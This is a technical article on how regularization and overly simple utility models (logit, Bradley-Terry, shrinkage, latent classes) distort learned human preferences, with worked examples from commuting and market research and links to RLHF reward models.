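# How much regularization toward simple utility models distorts learned human preferences

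## Preference models and what it means to regularize them

Preference learning means estimating what people value from the choices they make. Economists use it to forecast demand and to price things not sold separately, such as an hour saved on the way to work. Marketers use it to predict demand for products that would be expensive to make, and AI developers use it to train chatbots toward answers people prefer. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* begins its history of the field with Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s. The economist Daniel McFadden, who received the Nobel prize in 2000 for the theory of such choices, used that theory to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it was built.

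Most of these methods estimate a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options a person prefers. Because real preferences can be intricate and data on them are limited, analysts use techniques called regularization to keep the function simple. A simple function is easier to estimate, but it may misstate the person's preferences. How much it does so depends on the kind of simplification and on what the analyst wants from the model.

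### From a commute to a formula

Suppose a commuter can take a bus, which costs 2 dollars and takes 40 minutes, or a car, which costs 6 dollars and takes 20. The analyst records these attributes and the commuter's choice but cannot directly observe the utility behind it. Real data sets have the same structure. *Data Assembly and Estimation of Simple Multinomial Logit Models*, a chapter of a course on travel demand, uses 5,029 commutes from a 1990 survey of the San Francisco Bay Area. One traveller drove alone for 13 minutes when public transport would have taken 26, and another rode public transport for 23 minutes when driving would have taken 30.

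A random utility model splits the utility of each option into a part that the analyst can describe and a part that looks random from outside:

$$U_{nj} = V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj}, \qquad V_{nj} = \sum_k \beta_k x_{njk}$$

The subscript $n$ stands for the person, $j$ for the option and $k$ for the attribute. $x_{njk}$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in option $j$, for instance 40 minutes. The taste weight $\beta_k$ is how much one unit of that attribute adds to or subtracts from utility. The term $\varepsilon_{nj}$ covers everything else, such as rain or a heavy bag. The person chooses the option with the highest $U$.

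If the commuter's weights are −0.4 per dollar and −0.1 per minute, the describable utility is −0.8 − 4.0 = −4.8 for the bus and −2.4 − 2.0 = −4.4 for the car. The car's describable utility is 0.4 higher, but the commuter takes the bus on any day when the random part favours the bus by more than 0.4.

How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random part. If it follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), independently and identically for each option, the choice probabilities take the form of the multinomial logit:

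$$P_n(i) = \frac{\exp(\kappa V_{ni})}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa V_{nj})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all available options. Train (2003), in *Logit*, calls the logit model by far the easiest and most widely used model of discrete choice, largely because its formula needs no simulation or numerical integration.

The symbol $\kappa$ is choice sharpness, or how strongly differences in utility determine what people do. A higher $\kappa$ means less noise. In the notation used here, *The Multinomial Logit Model*, another chapter of the travel course, gives the random part of utility a variance of $\pi^2/(6\kappa^2)$. As $\kappa$ falls toward zero, all options become equally likely regardless of their utilities. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that choice data cannot separate sharpness from taste, because only the products $\kappa\beta_k$ enter the formula. Analysts therefore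 usually set $\kappa$ to 1 and estimate the weights on that scale. With $\kappa = 1$, the commuter drives with probability 0.60. Adding 100 to the utility of both options would not change that probability, because only differences in utility matter.

With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and was made for paired comparisons:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)}$$

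Here $i \succ j$ means that the person prefers $i$ to $j$, $r_i$ is the score of item $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A score may be a weighted sum of the item's attributes, as in the commute example, or a free parameter fitted separately for each item, like a chess player's rating.

Everyone in the multinomial logit has the same $\beta$. In *Random Utility*, a text on travel choice, this uniform response to cost and time is one of the model's defining assumptions, and a doubtful one, since unobserved personal traits generally do affect how people respond. The mixed logit drops it by letting the weights vary across the population:

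$$P_n(i) = \int \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot x_{ni})}{\sum_j \exp(\beta \cdot x_{nj})}\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the list of taste weights, $\beta \cdot x_{ni}$ is the weighted sum of the attributes of option $i$, and $f(\beta)$ describes how common each list of weights is. The analyst usually picks a family for $f$, such as the normal distribution, and estimates its average and spread. The integral is a weighted average of ordinary logit probabilities over the tastes in the population.

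*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) proves that, under mild conditions, a model of this form can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model arbitrarily closely. The theorem guarantees that suitable attributes and a suitable $f$ exist, but gives no practical guidance on how to find them or how many terms the approximation needs. The guarantee therefore does not extend to a mixed logit with an $f$ chosen for convenience.

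A latent class model replaces the continuous spread of tastes with a few groups:

$$P_n(i) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m \, \frac{\exp(\beta_m \cdot x_{ni})}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_m \cdot x_{nj})}$$

$M$ is the number of groups, $\beta_m$ holds the taste weights of group $m$, and $\pi_m$ is that group's share of the population, so the shares add up to 1. We don't observe which group each person belongs to. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, let the shares depend on personal characteristics. For a person who makes several choices, Hancock and Buckell multiply the probabilities of those choices within each group before averaging over groups, because the person's tastes stay the same from one choice to the next.

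### Reward models are logit models

Developers of language models want a model to give answers that people like, but people find it hard to score a paragraph and much easier to tell which of two paragraphs is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore collect such comparisons, use them to fit a reward model that scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

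Write $q$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the answer that the human judge preferred and $y^-$ for the other. The standard reward model gives each answer a score $r_\theta(q, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and sets

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(q, y^+) - r_\theta(q, y^-)\big)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average over all comparisons of

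$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(q, y^+) - r_\theta(q, y^-)\big)$$

which is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the judgments. Put $\beta \cdot x$ in place of $r_\theta$ and the first line is the formula for bus or car. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accordingly classes it as a binary logit. Koyejo makes the same translation in vocabulary: what choice modellers call utility is what reinforcement learning calls reward.

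The two models differ in where the attributes come from. The transport analyst decides in advance that cost and time matter. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. This last step is still a weighted sum, but the network supplies the attributes, which can be complicated functions of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design as the most common, and it remained the standard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), where reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The theory in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly treats the task as estimating an unknown utility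 function of a known numerical representation of the text.

A reward model thus avoids the commuter model's most obvious simplification, that utility is linear in a few chosen attributes, but it keeps others. It gives each answer a single score, although the RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as multidimensional. It assumes logistic noise, and it is usually trained on pooled comparisons from many judges, so an answer gets the same score for all of them.

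### Forms of regularization

Regularization is any method that pulls a fitted model toward a simpler one. Analysts want it because most people supply only a few noisy choices, and a model with too much freedom would fit the noise as if it were preference. They also want weights they can interpret and explain to whoever has to act on them.

The most familiar device is a penalty on the weights. Without it, the analyst picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. With it, the analyst maximizes

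$$\sum_{t} \log P(c_t \mid \beta) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k \beta_k^2$$

where $c_t$ is the $t$-th observed choice and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes. As $\lambda$ grows without limit every weight goes to zero, and the fitted model treats all options as equally good. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* applies the same squared penalty to the free scores of a Bradley-Terry model and shows its second meaning: it is equivalent to a prior belief that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ is a confident belief that differences between options are small. Analysts commonly choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

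The lasso penalizes the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, and it can set some weights to exactly zero, which removes those attributes from the model. Stopping training early has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because gradient-based fitting starts from simple models and moves toward complex ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of reward models most commonly stop after one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

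Shrinkage need not aim at zero. When the analyst wants separate weights $\beta_n$ for each person, the natural target is the population average $b$. In its simplest form, with the population already described, the analyst maximizes for each person

$$\sum_{t} \log P(c_{nt} \mid \beta_n) \; - \; \frac{1}{2} (\beta_n - b)^{\top} \Omega^{-1} (\beta_n - b)$$

where $c_{nt}$ is that person's $t$-th choice and $\Omega$ measures how widely tastes vary around the average. A commuter with two recorded trips ends up close to $b$, while one with two hundred gets weights that mostly reflect those trips. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayes, a method that marketers use, as the seminar text *Discrete Choice and Bayesian Methods* describes, to get individual estimates good enough for targeting.

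A restriction works differently. It rules out some utility functions before the fitting starts, so more data cannot bring them back, whereas a penalty of fixed strength loses its grip as choices accumulate. Four restrictions are common:

- **Linear utility.** The fifth minute of a journey costs the commuter as much as the fiftieth, and a minute on a crowded bus costs as much as a minute in a comfortable car.
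- **Few attributes.** The analyst measures cost and time and leaves comfort and reliability in the random part.
- **One function for everyone.** A student and a surgeon have the same weights on money and time.
- **Few latent dimensions.** A small number of hidden factors or groups has to account for all the variety in tastes.

Assuming that a few factors generate all the values in a model can greatly reduce the number of parameters. Rawat describes a demand model for a Chinese producer of instant noodles with 176 products, in which revenue depends on a large table of numbers linking products and prices to regions and seasons. The modellers assume that a few factors, such as flavour preference and price sensitivity, generate the whole table. For a table of 100 rows and 50 columns, three factors cut the count from 5,000 free numbers to about 450. Latent classes also reduce the number of parameters,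 but they can leave out some kinds of preferences. Hancock and Buckell give an example in which one class cares about cost but not quality, and the other about quality but not cost, so the model can't represent a person who cares about both.

The two kinds of device sometimes overlap. The noodle model gets its few factors from a penalty that favours tables with a simple structure. If the analyst sets $\Omega$ in the formula above close to zero, shrinkage pulls everyone's weights almost to the average, which in effect restricts the model to one function for everyone.

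### Four measures of distortion

Distortion is the gap between true and learned preferences, and its size depends on the quantity in which one measures it.

The most direct comparison is between *predicted choice probabilities* and actual choices. If the model assigns a 60% chance to taking the car, the analyst checks how often people drive. A model is well calibrated if events it assigns a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

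The *ranking of options* ignores how much better one option is than another. The usual score is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly.

*Trade-offs* are ratios of taste weights. The commuter would pay $\beta_{\text{time}} / \beta_{\text{cost}}$ = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 dollars to save a minute, or 15 dollars an hour. Choice sharpness cancels out of the ratio. Transport studies are often done solely to estimate such figures. Small's *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling* uses the value of time and reliability in urban travel as its main example of what choice models are for.

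The *value lost in a decision* is the true utility of the best available action minus the true utility of the action that looks best under the learned model. For a language model trained on a reward model, it is how much more people value the best answers the system could have given than the answers it learns to give.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a city could build a bus lane that saves each rider ten minutes, but would have to raise the fare by 3 dollars to pay for it. The table compares the commuter's true weights with two fitted models. All the numbers are invented.

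| | True preferences | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per dollar | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Weight per minute | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Probability of driving | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Option ranked first | car | car | car |
| Value of an hour saved | 15 dollars | 15 dollars | 24 dollars |
| Decision on the bus lane | reject | reject | build |
| Value lost per bus trip | none | none | 0.50 dollars |

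Model A has both weights at half their true size, which might result from a heavy penalty. It understates how predictable the commuter is, but the trade-off and the decision are unchanged. Model B predicts this particular choice perfectly but gets the value of time wrong by 60%. A city relying on Model B would charge riders 3 dollars for ten minutes that are worth 2.50 to them.

An analyst who tested model B only on trips like this one would miss its error, which appears when the attributes change. If the car trip rises to 10 dollars, the true probability of driving drops to 0.23, while model B still predicts an even split. Stanford advises evaluating with several metrics because different metrics may favour different models, but the test choices also have to vary in the attributes that the decision will change. The loss from the error depends on the decision. With a fare rise of 2 dollars,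 both models and the true preferences would lead to approval of the bus lane, so model B's error about the value of time would cause riders no loss.

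## How penalties and shrinkage change estimated preferences

In the bus-lane example, model A estimated both of the commuter's weights at half their true size, and a city that relied on it still made the right decision. Penalties seldom shrink all weights by the same proportion. They shrink a weight more when the data contain less evidence about it, so two equally important attributes can receive very different estimated weights.

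### A squared penalty on a single weight

Suppose a guaranteed seat adds 1 unit to the utility of a bus trip. In $n$ comparisons the two trips are identical except that one of them comes with the seat. With choice sharpness set to 1, the person picks that trip with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. To separate the effect of the penalty from luck, assume that the choices split in exactly this proportion. The analyst then picks the estimate $\hat\beta$ that maximizes

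$$n\big[\sigma(1)\log\sigma(\hat\beta) + (1-\sigma(1))\log(1-\sigma(\hat\beta))\big] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\hat\beta^2$$

At the maximum the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

$$n\big(\sigma(1) - \sigma(\hat\beta)\big) = \lambda\hat\beta$$

The left side is the number of times the person chose the seat minus the number of times the fitted weight predicts. With no penalty the two numbers must agree, so $\hat\beta = 1$. With any positive $\lambda$ the model has to predict too few choices of the seat, and the estimate falls below 1. Near a weight of 1 the logistic function rises by about 0.2 per unit, so the solution is roughly

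$$\hat\beta \approx \frac{0.2\,n}{0.2\,n + \lambda}$$

Each comparison counts for about 0.2 against a penalty of $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and we add a second attribute, a step-free entrance, which is also worth exactly 1 to this person. The options differ on the seat in 1,000 comparisons but on the entrance in only 20. Solving the exact equation gives estimates of 0.95 for the seat and 0.31 for the entrance, so the seat appears to matter about three times as much.

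That error also distorts the estimated dollar values. Suppose the cost weight is −0.4 per dollar and the analyst estimates it correctly. Each attribute is then worth 2.50 dollars a trip to this person, but the fitted model values the seat at 2.38 dollars and the entrance at 0.77. A bus company relying on the model would decline to provide the entrance at a cost of 1.50 dollars a trip, and the person would lose a dollar of net value on every trip.

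More data corrects this. With 100 times as many comparisons of both kinds, the entrance appears in 2,000 of them and its weight recovers to 0.98, because the evidence grows while the penalty stays at 10.

The penalty distorts the trade-offs only because it shrinks the two weights unequally. If it had multiplied both by the same factor, as in model A, the ranking of options and the trade-offs would not have changed.

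Units also make the penalty uneven. A weight of −0.4 per dollar becomes −0.004 when fares are recorded in cents, and its square is 10,000 times smaller, so the penalty barely affects the cost weight. Analysts usually correct for this by rescaling each attribute by its standard deviation in the data, as Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar (2017) did in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* for the continuous attributes of mobile phone plans. Rescaling the rare entrance this way would loosen the penalty on it roughly in proportion to its rarity. The two weights would then shrink about equally, but the analyst would have little protection against noise in the weight with the least evidence behind it.

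### The belief behind a penalty

The normal prior behind a squared penalty helps in judging whether $\lambda = 10$ is reasonable. Its variance is $1/\lambda$, so its standard deviation is 0.32 and a true weight of 1 lies more than three standard deviations from zero. An analyst who uses this penalty in effect assumes that fewer than one weight in 600 is as large as the two in the example. With $\lambda = 1$, the prior's standard deviation is 1, which suits weights of this size, and the entrance gets 0.80 from the same 20 comparisons.

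The absolute-value penalty, $\lambda|\hat\beta|$, corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal. For a positive estimate the condition becomes

$$n\big(\sigma(1) - \sigma(\hat\beta)\big) = \lambda$$

The absolute-value penalty pulls the estimate toward zero with the same strength however small the weight is. At zero, the choices pull the other way with a force of $n(\sigma(1) - 0.5)$, or about $0.23n$. If that force is less than $\lambda$, the estimate stays at exactly zero. With $\lambda = 10$, this happens to any attribute of true weight 1 that separates the options in 43 comparisons or fewer, and the step-free entrance drops out of the model. A squared penalty's pull, $\lambda\hat\beta$, fades as the weight approaches zero, so even slight evidence moves the estimate off zero.

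| Penalty | Comparisons (seat, entrance) | Seat | Entrance | Seat ÷ entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 and 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Squared, λ = 1 | 1,000 and 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Squared, λ = 10 | 1,000 and 20 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Squared, λ = 10 | 100,000 and 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Absolute, λ = 10 | 1,000 and 20 | 0.95 | 0 | no limit |

### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

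The unpenalized fit looks perfect in the first row of the table only because the choices were assumed to split in exactly the expected proportion. In real samples the split varies. If the person chooses the entrance 17 times out of 20, the unpenalized estimate is 1.73, and if they choose it 12 times, it is 0.41. With five comparisons, there is a 21% chance that the person picks the entrance every time. The unpenalized estimate is then infinite, because no finite weight makes the choice certain. A squared penalty with $\lambda = 1$ gives an estimate of 1.18 for those same five choices.

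Statisticians compare such estimators by their mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth over all the samples that might have occurred. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A penalty adds bias but reduces variance. With 20 comparisons, the mean squared error can be calculated by going through every possible outcome. Without a penalty it is 0.31, excluding the roughly 1 in 500 samples that give an infinite estimate. With $\lambda = 1$ it is more than 40% lower, at 0.18, but with $\lambda = 10$ it is 0.50, which is worse than using no penalty.

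Shrinkage helps most when there are many weights to estimate and few answers, as is normal in conjoint analysis. In this kind of market research, people rate or choose among hypothetical products described by their attributes. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser explain that when each person judges few products relative to the number of weights, small changes in the answers can cause large changes in the least-squares estimates. Ridge regression, which adds a squared penalty to least squares, reduces this instability. In simulations for *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation* (Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia, 2005), a method from statistical learning theory handled noise significantly better than standard logistic regression and never did worse than the best of the three methods it was compared with.

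Cross-validation is the usual safeguard against a penalty as heavy as the one in the example, but it works poorly for rare attributes because it picks the $\lambda$ that best predicts held-out choices overall. If the entrance matters in 20 of 1,020 comparisons, a badly wrong weight on it affects only about 2% of the held-out choices. Nearly all the others depend on the seat, whose weight hardly changes between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$.

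### Shrinkage toward the average person

How far shrinkage pulls a person's weights toward the population average $b$ depends on how many answers that person has given. Consider one weight and suppose that tastes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\omega$. A person gives $T$ answers, and the variance of an estimate based on those answers alone is $v/T$. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

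$$\tilde\beta = w\,\hat\beta_{\text{own}} + (1 - w)\,b, \qquad w = \frac{T}{T + v/\omega^2}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the person's own data. In a logit model with an attribute that differs by one unit, $v$ is about 5, so $v/\omega^2$ is about 20 when $\omega$ is 0.5. The estimate for a commuter with two recorded trips then puts 9% of the weight on their own choices and 91% on everyone else's. The weight on their own choices rises to 50% after 20 trips and 91% after 200.

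On average, the estimate differs from the person's true weight $\beta$ by $(1-w)(b-\beta)$, so the error is large only for people who have given few answers and also have unusual tastes. If the average weight $b$ is 1 and each person gives ten answers, so that $w$ is one third, someone whose true weight is 1.2 gets an estimate of 1.07 on average, while someone whose true weight is 2 gets 1.33.

Shrinkage still improves the estimates for most people. With ten answers, an estimate from the person's own data has a mean squared error of 0.50, and shrinkage cuts the population average to 0.17. But in this example it makes the estimate worse for the about 5% of people whose weight is more than 1 unit (two standard deviations) from the average. An analyst who looks only at average accuracy would see a threefold improvement and miss the people whose estimates got worse.

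### Two groups under one bell curve

The weighted average above is the best estimate only if tastes follow a single bell curve. Suppose instead that half the population has a weight of −1 on an attribute such as spiciness and the other half has a weight of +1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Nobody in this population is indifferent, but under a normal prior with this mean and standard deviation, indifference is the most common taste.

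With ten answers, $w$ is two thirds, so a person whose answers point to exactly +1 gets an estimate of 0.67. An analyst who knew there were two groups would estimate 0.96, because answers like these are far more likely to come from the group at +1. The bell curve has the right average and spread, but it still pulls every estimate toward the average, where no one's actual preference lies.

Two marketing studies bear on how much this matters and on how to choose the amount of shrinkage. The earlier one, *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* by Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007), keeps a single population average. For rating data it minimizes

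$$\sum_i \lVert Y_i - X_i\beta_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i (\beta_i - b)^\top D^{-1} (\beta_i - b)$$

where $Y_i$ holds person $i$'s ratings and $X_i$ the attributes of the products rated. The matrix $D$ describes the directions in which tastes vary. Its diagonal entries must sum to 1, so $\lambda$ alone sets the overall amount of shrinkage, and cross-validation chooses it.

Hierarchical Bayes also learns the spread of tastes from the data, but the analyst has to supply a prior on that spread. Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia point out that the settings of this prior affect the amount of shrinkage. Their method doesn't require the analyst to choose such settings. According to Chen and colleagues, it outperformed standard hierarchical Bayes models that assume a single-peaked distribution of tastes.

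Chen and colleagues extended the idea to populations with several peaks. Their method first searches for groups by giving each person a set of group-level weights and penalizing the distance between these sets for every pair of people. Because the distance is not squared, many of these distances become exactly zero, just as an absolute-value penalty can set a weight to zero, and those people merge into one group. The penalty also biases the weights, so the method keeps only the grouping and discards the first estimates. In a second stage, it shrinks each person toward their group's average. Cross-validation chooses both the grouping and the amount of shrinkage.

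To test it, they simulated 100 people who rated products with six attributes at three levels each. They varied the number of groups (two or three), the number of ratings per person (18 or 27), the noise, and how much tastes differed within a group. This gave 56 conditions, each with five data sets. They drew the groups' true weights from the range −1.7 to 1.7. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in individual weights for two groups, 18 ratings per person and the higher noise level.

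| Variance of tastes within groups | Groups, then shrinkage (Chen) | Single average (Evgeniou) | Hierarchical Bayes, several bell curves | Latent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

When the groups are tight, assuming a single average raises the error by half. As the groups spread out and begin to overlap, this added error nearly disappears. Although the hierarchical Bayes model could represent several groups, it had the largest error in the first row. Chen and colleagues attribute this to too little shrinkage, caused by the priors that the analyst sets in advance.

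The latent class model fails in the opposite situation because it allows no differences within a group. Extra data can reduce the effect of a penalty, but it does not relax this restriction. Across all conditions, going from 18 to 27 ratings lowered the error of the three models with individual shrinkage by 0.04 to 0.06, while the latent class model improved by a statistically insignificant 0.01.

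The new method was best, or statistically tied for best, at estimating individual weights in 51 of 56 conditions with ratings and 31 of 56 with choices. Choices carry less information than ratings, and with choices the plain latent class model did best when people within each group had similar preferences. With two groups, 16 choices per person and high noise, its error was 0.36, against 0.55 for the new method and about 0.7 for the other two. If people within a group are nearly identical, treating them as identical distorts the estimates little and makes them much less noisy.

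The method can distort estimates for small minorities because it merges any group with less than 10% of the respondents into the nearest larger one. The first stage often produced a few tiny groups, many with only one or two people, and these may well be noise. But if 8% of customers had distinct tastes, the second stage would shrink their estimated preferences toward the average of a group to which they don't belong.

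### Similar predictions, different prices

The true weights of real people are unknown, so Chen and colleagues compared how well each method predicted ratings. In one data set, which Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia had also used, 180 people rated 20 hypothetical computers on a scale from 0 to 10. The methods estimated each person's 14 weights from 16 ratings, which would be nearly impossible to do well without shrinkage. On the other four computers, the single-average method had a typical error of 1.61 points, the same as the method with groups, compared with 1.66 for hierarchical Bayes and 1.86 for latent classes. The distribution of estimated tastes looked single-peaked, so assuming one peak did not make the predictions worse.

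A second data set had 188 people choosing among hotels. The four models correctly predicted between 59% and 64% of held-out choices, so a marketer might have thought it made little difference which one to use. The researchers then asked each model for the price that would maximize revenue from one particular hotel:

| Model | Held-out choices predicted | Best price | Share of people willing to pay over 300 dollars |
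|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, then shrinkage | 63% | 216 dollars | 35% |
| Latent classes | 59% | 458 dollars | 41% |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 64% | 477 dollars | 51% |
| Single average | 61% | 790 dollars | 43% |

The estimates of willingness to pay differ by a factor of nearly four. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price weight, so when that weight is close to zero, a modest error in it can change the estimate enormously while barely changing the predicted choices. Chen and colleagues favour 216 dollars because no hotel in the survey cost more than 250, which makes the other three estimates extrapolations. That is a reasonable argument that 216 is plausible, but nobody knows the correct figure. The firmer finding is that the choice of regularization method can dominate a pricing decision even when it hardly affects prediction.

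### Penalizing curves for bending

Penalties can also act on the shape of a utility function. Researchers in multiple-criteria decision aiding, which models a decision-maker's preferences from example judgments, often give each attribute its own curve and add the curves up. A curve made of enough short straight pieces can take almost any shape, including shapes that only fit noise.

Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *A preference learning framework for multiple criteria sorting*, therefore add a penalty of the form

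$$C_1 \sum_k W_k^2 + C_2 \sum_k \sum_t \big(s_k^{t+1} - s_k^{t}\big)^2$$

$W_k$ is the total weight of attribute $k$, or how much utility rises from the attribute's worst level to its best, and $s_k^t$ is the slope of the attribute's curve on the $t$-th piece. The second term penalizes every change of slope. As $C_2$ grows, the curves straighten, and in the limit the model becomes the ordinary linear one. At moderate values of $C_2$, a curve can bend if enough examples support it.

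The first term penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights have to add up to 1, that sum is smallest when they are all equal. The penalty is meant to keep any one attribute from dominating, but it would distort the estimated preferences of someone for whom one attribute really does dominate.

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues used 500 universities ranked by a weighted sum of six criteria, so the true utility was linear. They sorted the universities into five classes of 100, then fitted models on 70% of the universities and predicted the classes of the rest, repeating this 100 times. Models with the penalty classified about 93% of universities correctly, compared with 82% to 87% for four versions of an older method without the penalty.

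The gain came from lower variance in the estimated weights. Both kinds of model came close to the true citation weight of 0.40 on average, but across random splits the older method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07, compared with less than 0.01 with the penalty. However, the true relationship was linear, so this penalty pulled the estimates toward the right answer. The older method also measured fit differently, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

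A later experiment removed that advantage by using randomly generated curves as the true utility. It also made the training labels less certain by spreading 20% of each university's label over neighbouring classes. The flexible models with a penalty still chose the right class for about 88% of universities. A model restricted to straight lines did so for 60% to 65%, and more examples would not remove that error. With the same kind of labels and a linear true utility, all the models had scored 87% or 88%. Flexibility therefore lost almost no accuracy when the true utility was linear and added more than 20 percentage points when it was curved. The 350 training examples helped because they gave cross-validation enough data to set the penalty well.

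A decision-maker who has judged only a handful of options offers much less to go on. For such cases Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, penalize the number of criteria as well as the bending of the curves. They minimize

$$C \times \text{fitting error} + p\,\varphi + (\text{number of criteria used})$$

where $\varphi$ limits how much a curve may change between neighbouring pieces. They argue that people with many criteria before them attend to only a few, in which case a model with few criteria is also the more accurate one. If $C$ is small the model can end up with a single criterion. The two kinds of simplicity also compete: a large $p$ makes the curves straighter, but the model may then need more criteria to explain the same judgments.

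An omitted criterion is hard to interpret. As in the step-free entrance example, an attribute can get a weight of zero because it rarely decided a choice, even if the person cares about it a great deal. Zhou and colleagues face a related problem because several different small sets of criteria can often reproduce the same judgments perfectly. When the judgments are consistent, their method lists every set that reproduces them but would no longer do so if any criterion were removed. The model needs a criterion that appears in all of these sets, but if a criterion appears in only some, we can't tell from the judgments alone whether the person used it.

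## What a utility function that is too simple leaves out

If a utility model is too simple to represent a person's real preferences, it will learn different ones even with unlimited data. Which ones it learns depends partly on which choices the analyst collected.

### What a Bradley-Terry model learns when it is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out where Bradley-Terry training ends up when no set of scores can reproduce people's real choices. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true share of people who choose $i$ over $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons in the data that set $i$ against $j$. With unlimited data, training finds the scores that minimize

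$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, \text{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far a predicted probability $q$ is from a true probability $p$. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as the predicted probability of a choice that people sometimes make approaches zero. It appears here because the average training loss on a pair is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the scores.

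If some set of scores matches every $p_{ij}$, the minimum is zero and the weights $w_{ij}$ make no difference. Otherwise, reducing the errors on some pairs means leaving errors on others, and the pairs that appear most often count the most.

Suppose commuters compare a car, a bus with a guaranteed seat and the same bus without one. In this invented example, 90% choose the bus with a seat over the bus without one. The seat makes much less difference when the alternative is the car, which 55% choose over the bus with a seat and 60% choose over the bus without one. The table shows the true shares and the best Bradley-Terry fit for each of two ways of collecting the data.

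| Comparison | True share | Fit, all pairs equally common | Fit, first pair ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car over bus with seat | 55% | 43% | 53% |
| Car over bus without seat | 60% | 72% | 76% |
| Bus with seat over bus without | 90% | 78% | 74% |

When the analyst asks about all three pairs equally often, the model ranks the bus with a seat above the car, although most commuters prefer the car. Commuters choose that bus over the other bus so often that the model raises its score, and the model uses the same score to compare it with the car. When the analyst asks about the car and the bus with a seat ten times as often as about the other pairs, the model ranks the car first, even though the commuters' preferences are the same.

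Adding an option can have the same effect. If the data included only the car and the bus with a seat, the car would score higher, but adding the second bus reverses the order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports such a reversal in simulated training of a policy, the part of an AI system that picks answers. The trained policy almost always gave the answer the majority preferred when the data contained two answers, but almost always gave the other original answer when a third was added.

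### When a single score is enough

A Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if there is a positive number $h_i$ for each option such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = \frac{h_i}{h_j}$$

The scores are then the logarithms of these numbers, so odds must multiply along a chain. In the commuting example, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, for the car over the bus with a seat, and 9 for the bus with a seat over the bus without one. The odds for the car over the bus without a seat would therefore have to be 11, which means that 92% of people would choose the car, but the true figure is 60%.

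Pukdee and colleagues also express the condition in terms of how the data are generated. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning answer comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the losing answer comes independently from another, $p_-$. Then the model fits exactly, and the score of an answer $y$ is $\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$. Conversely, any preferences the model can fit could have been generated this way.

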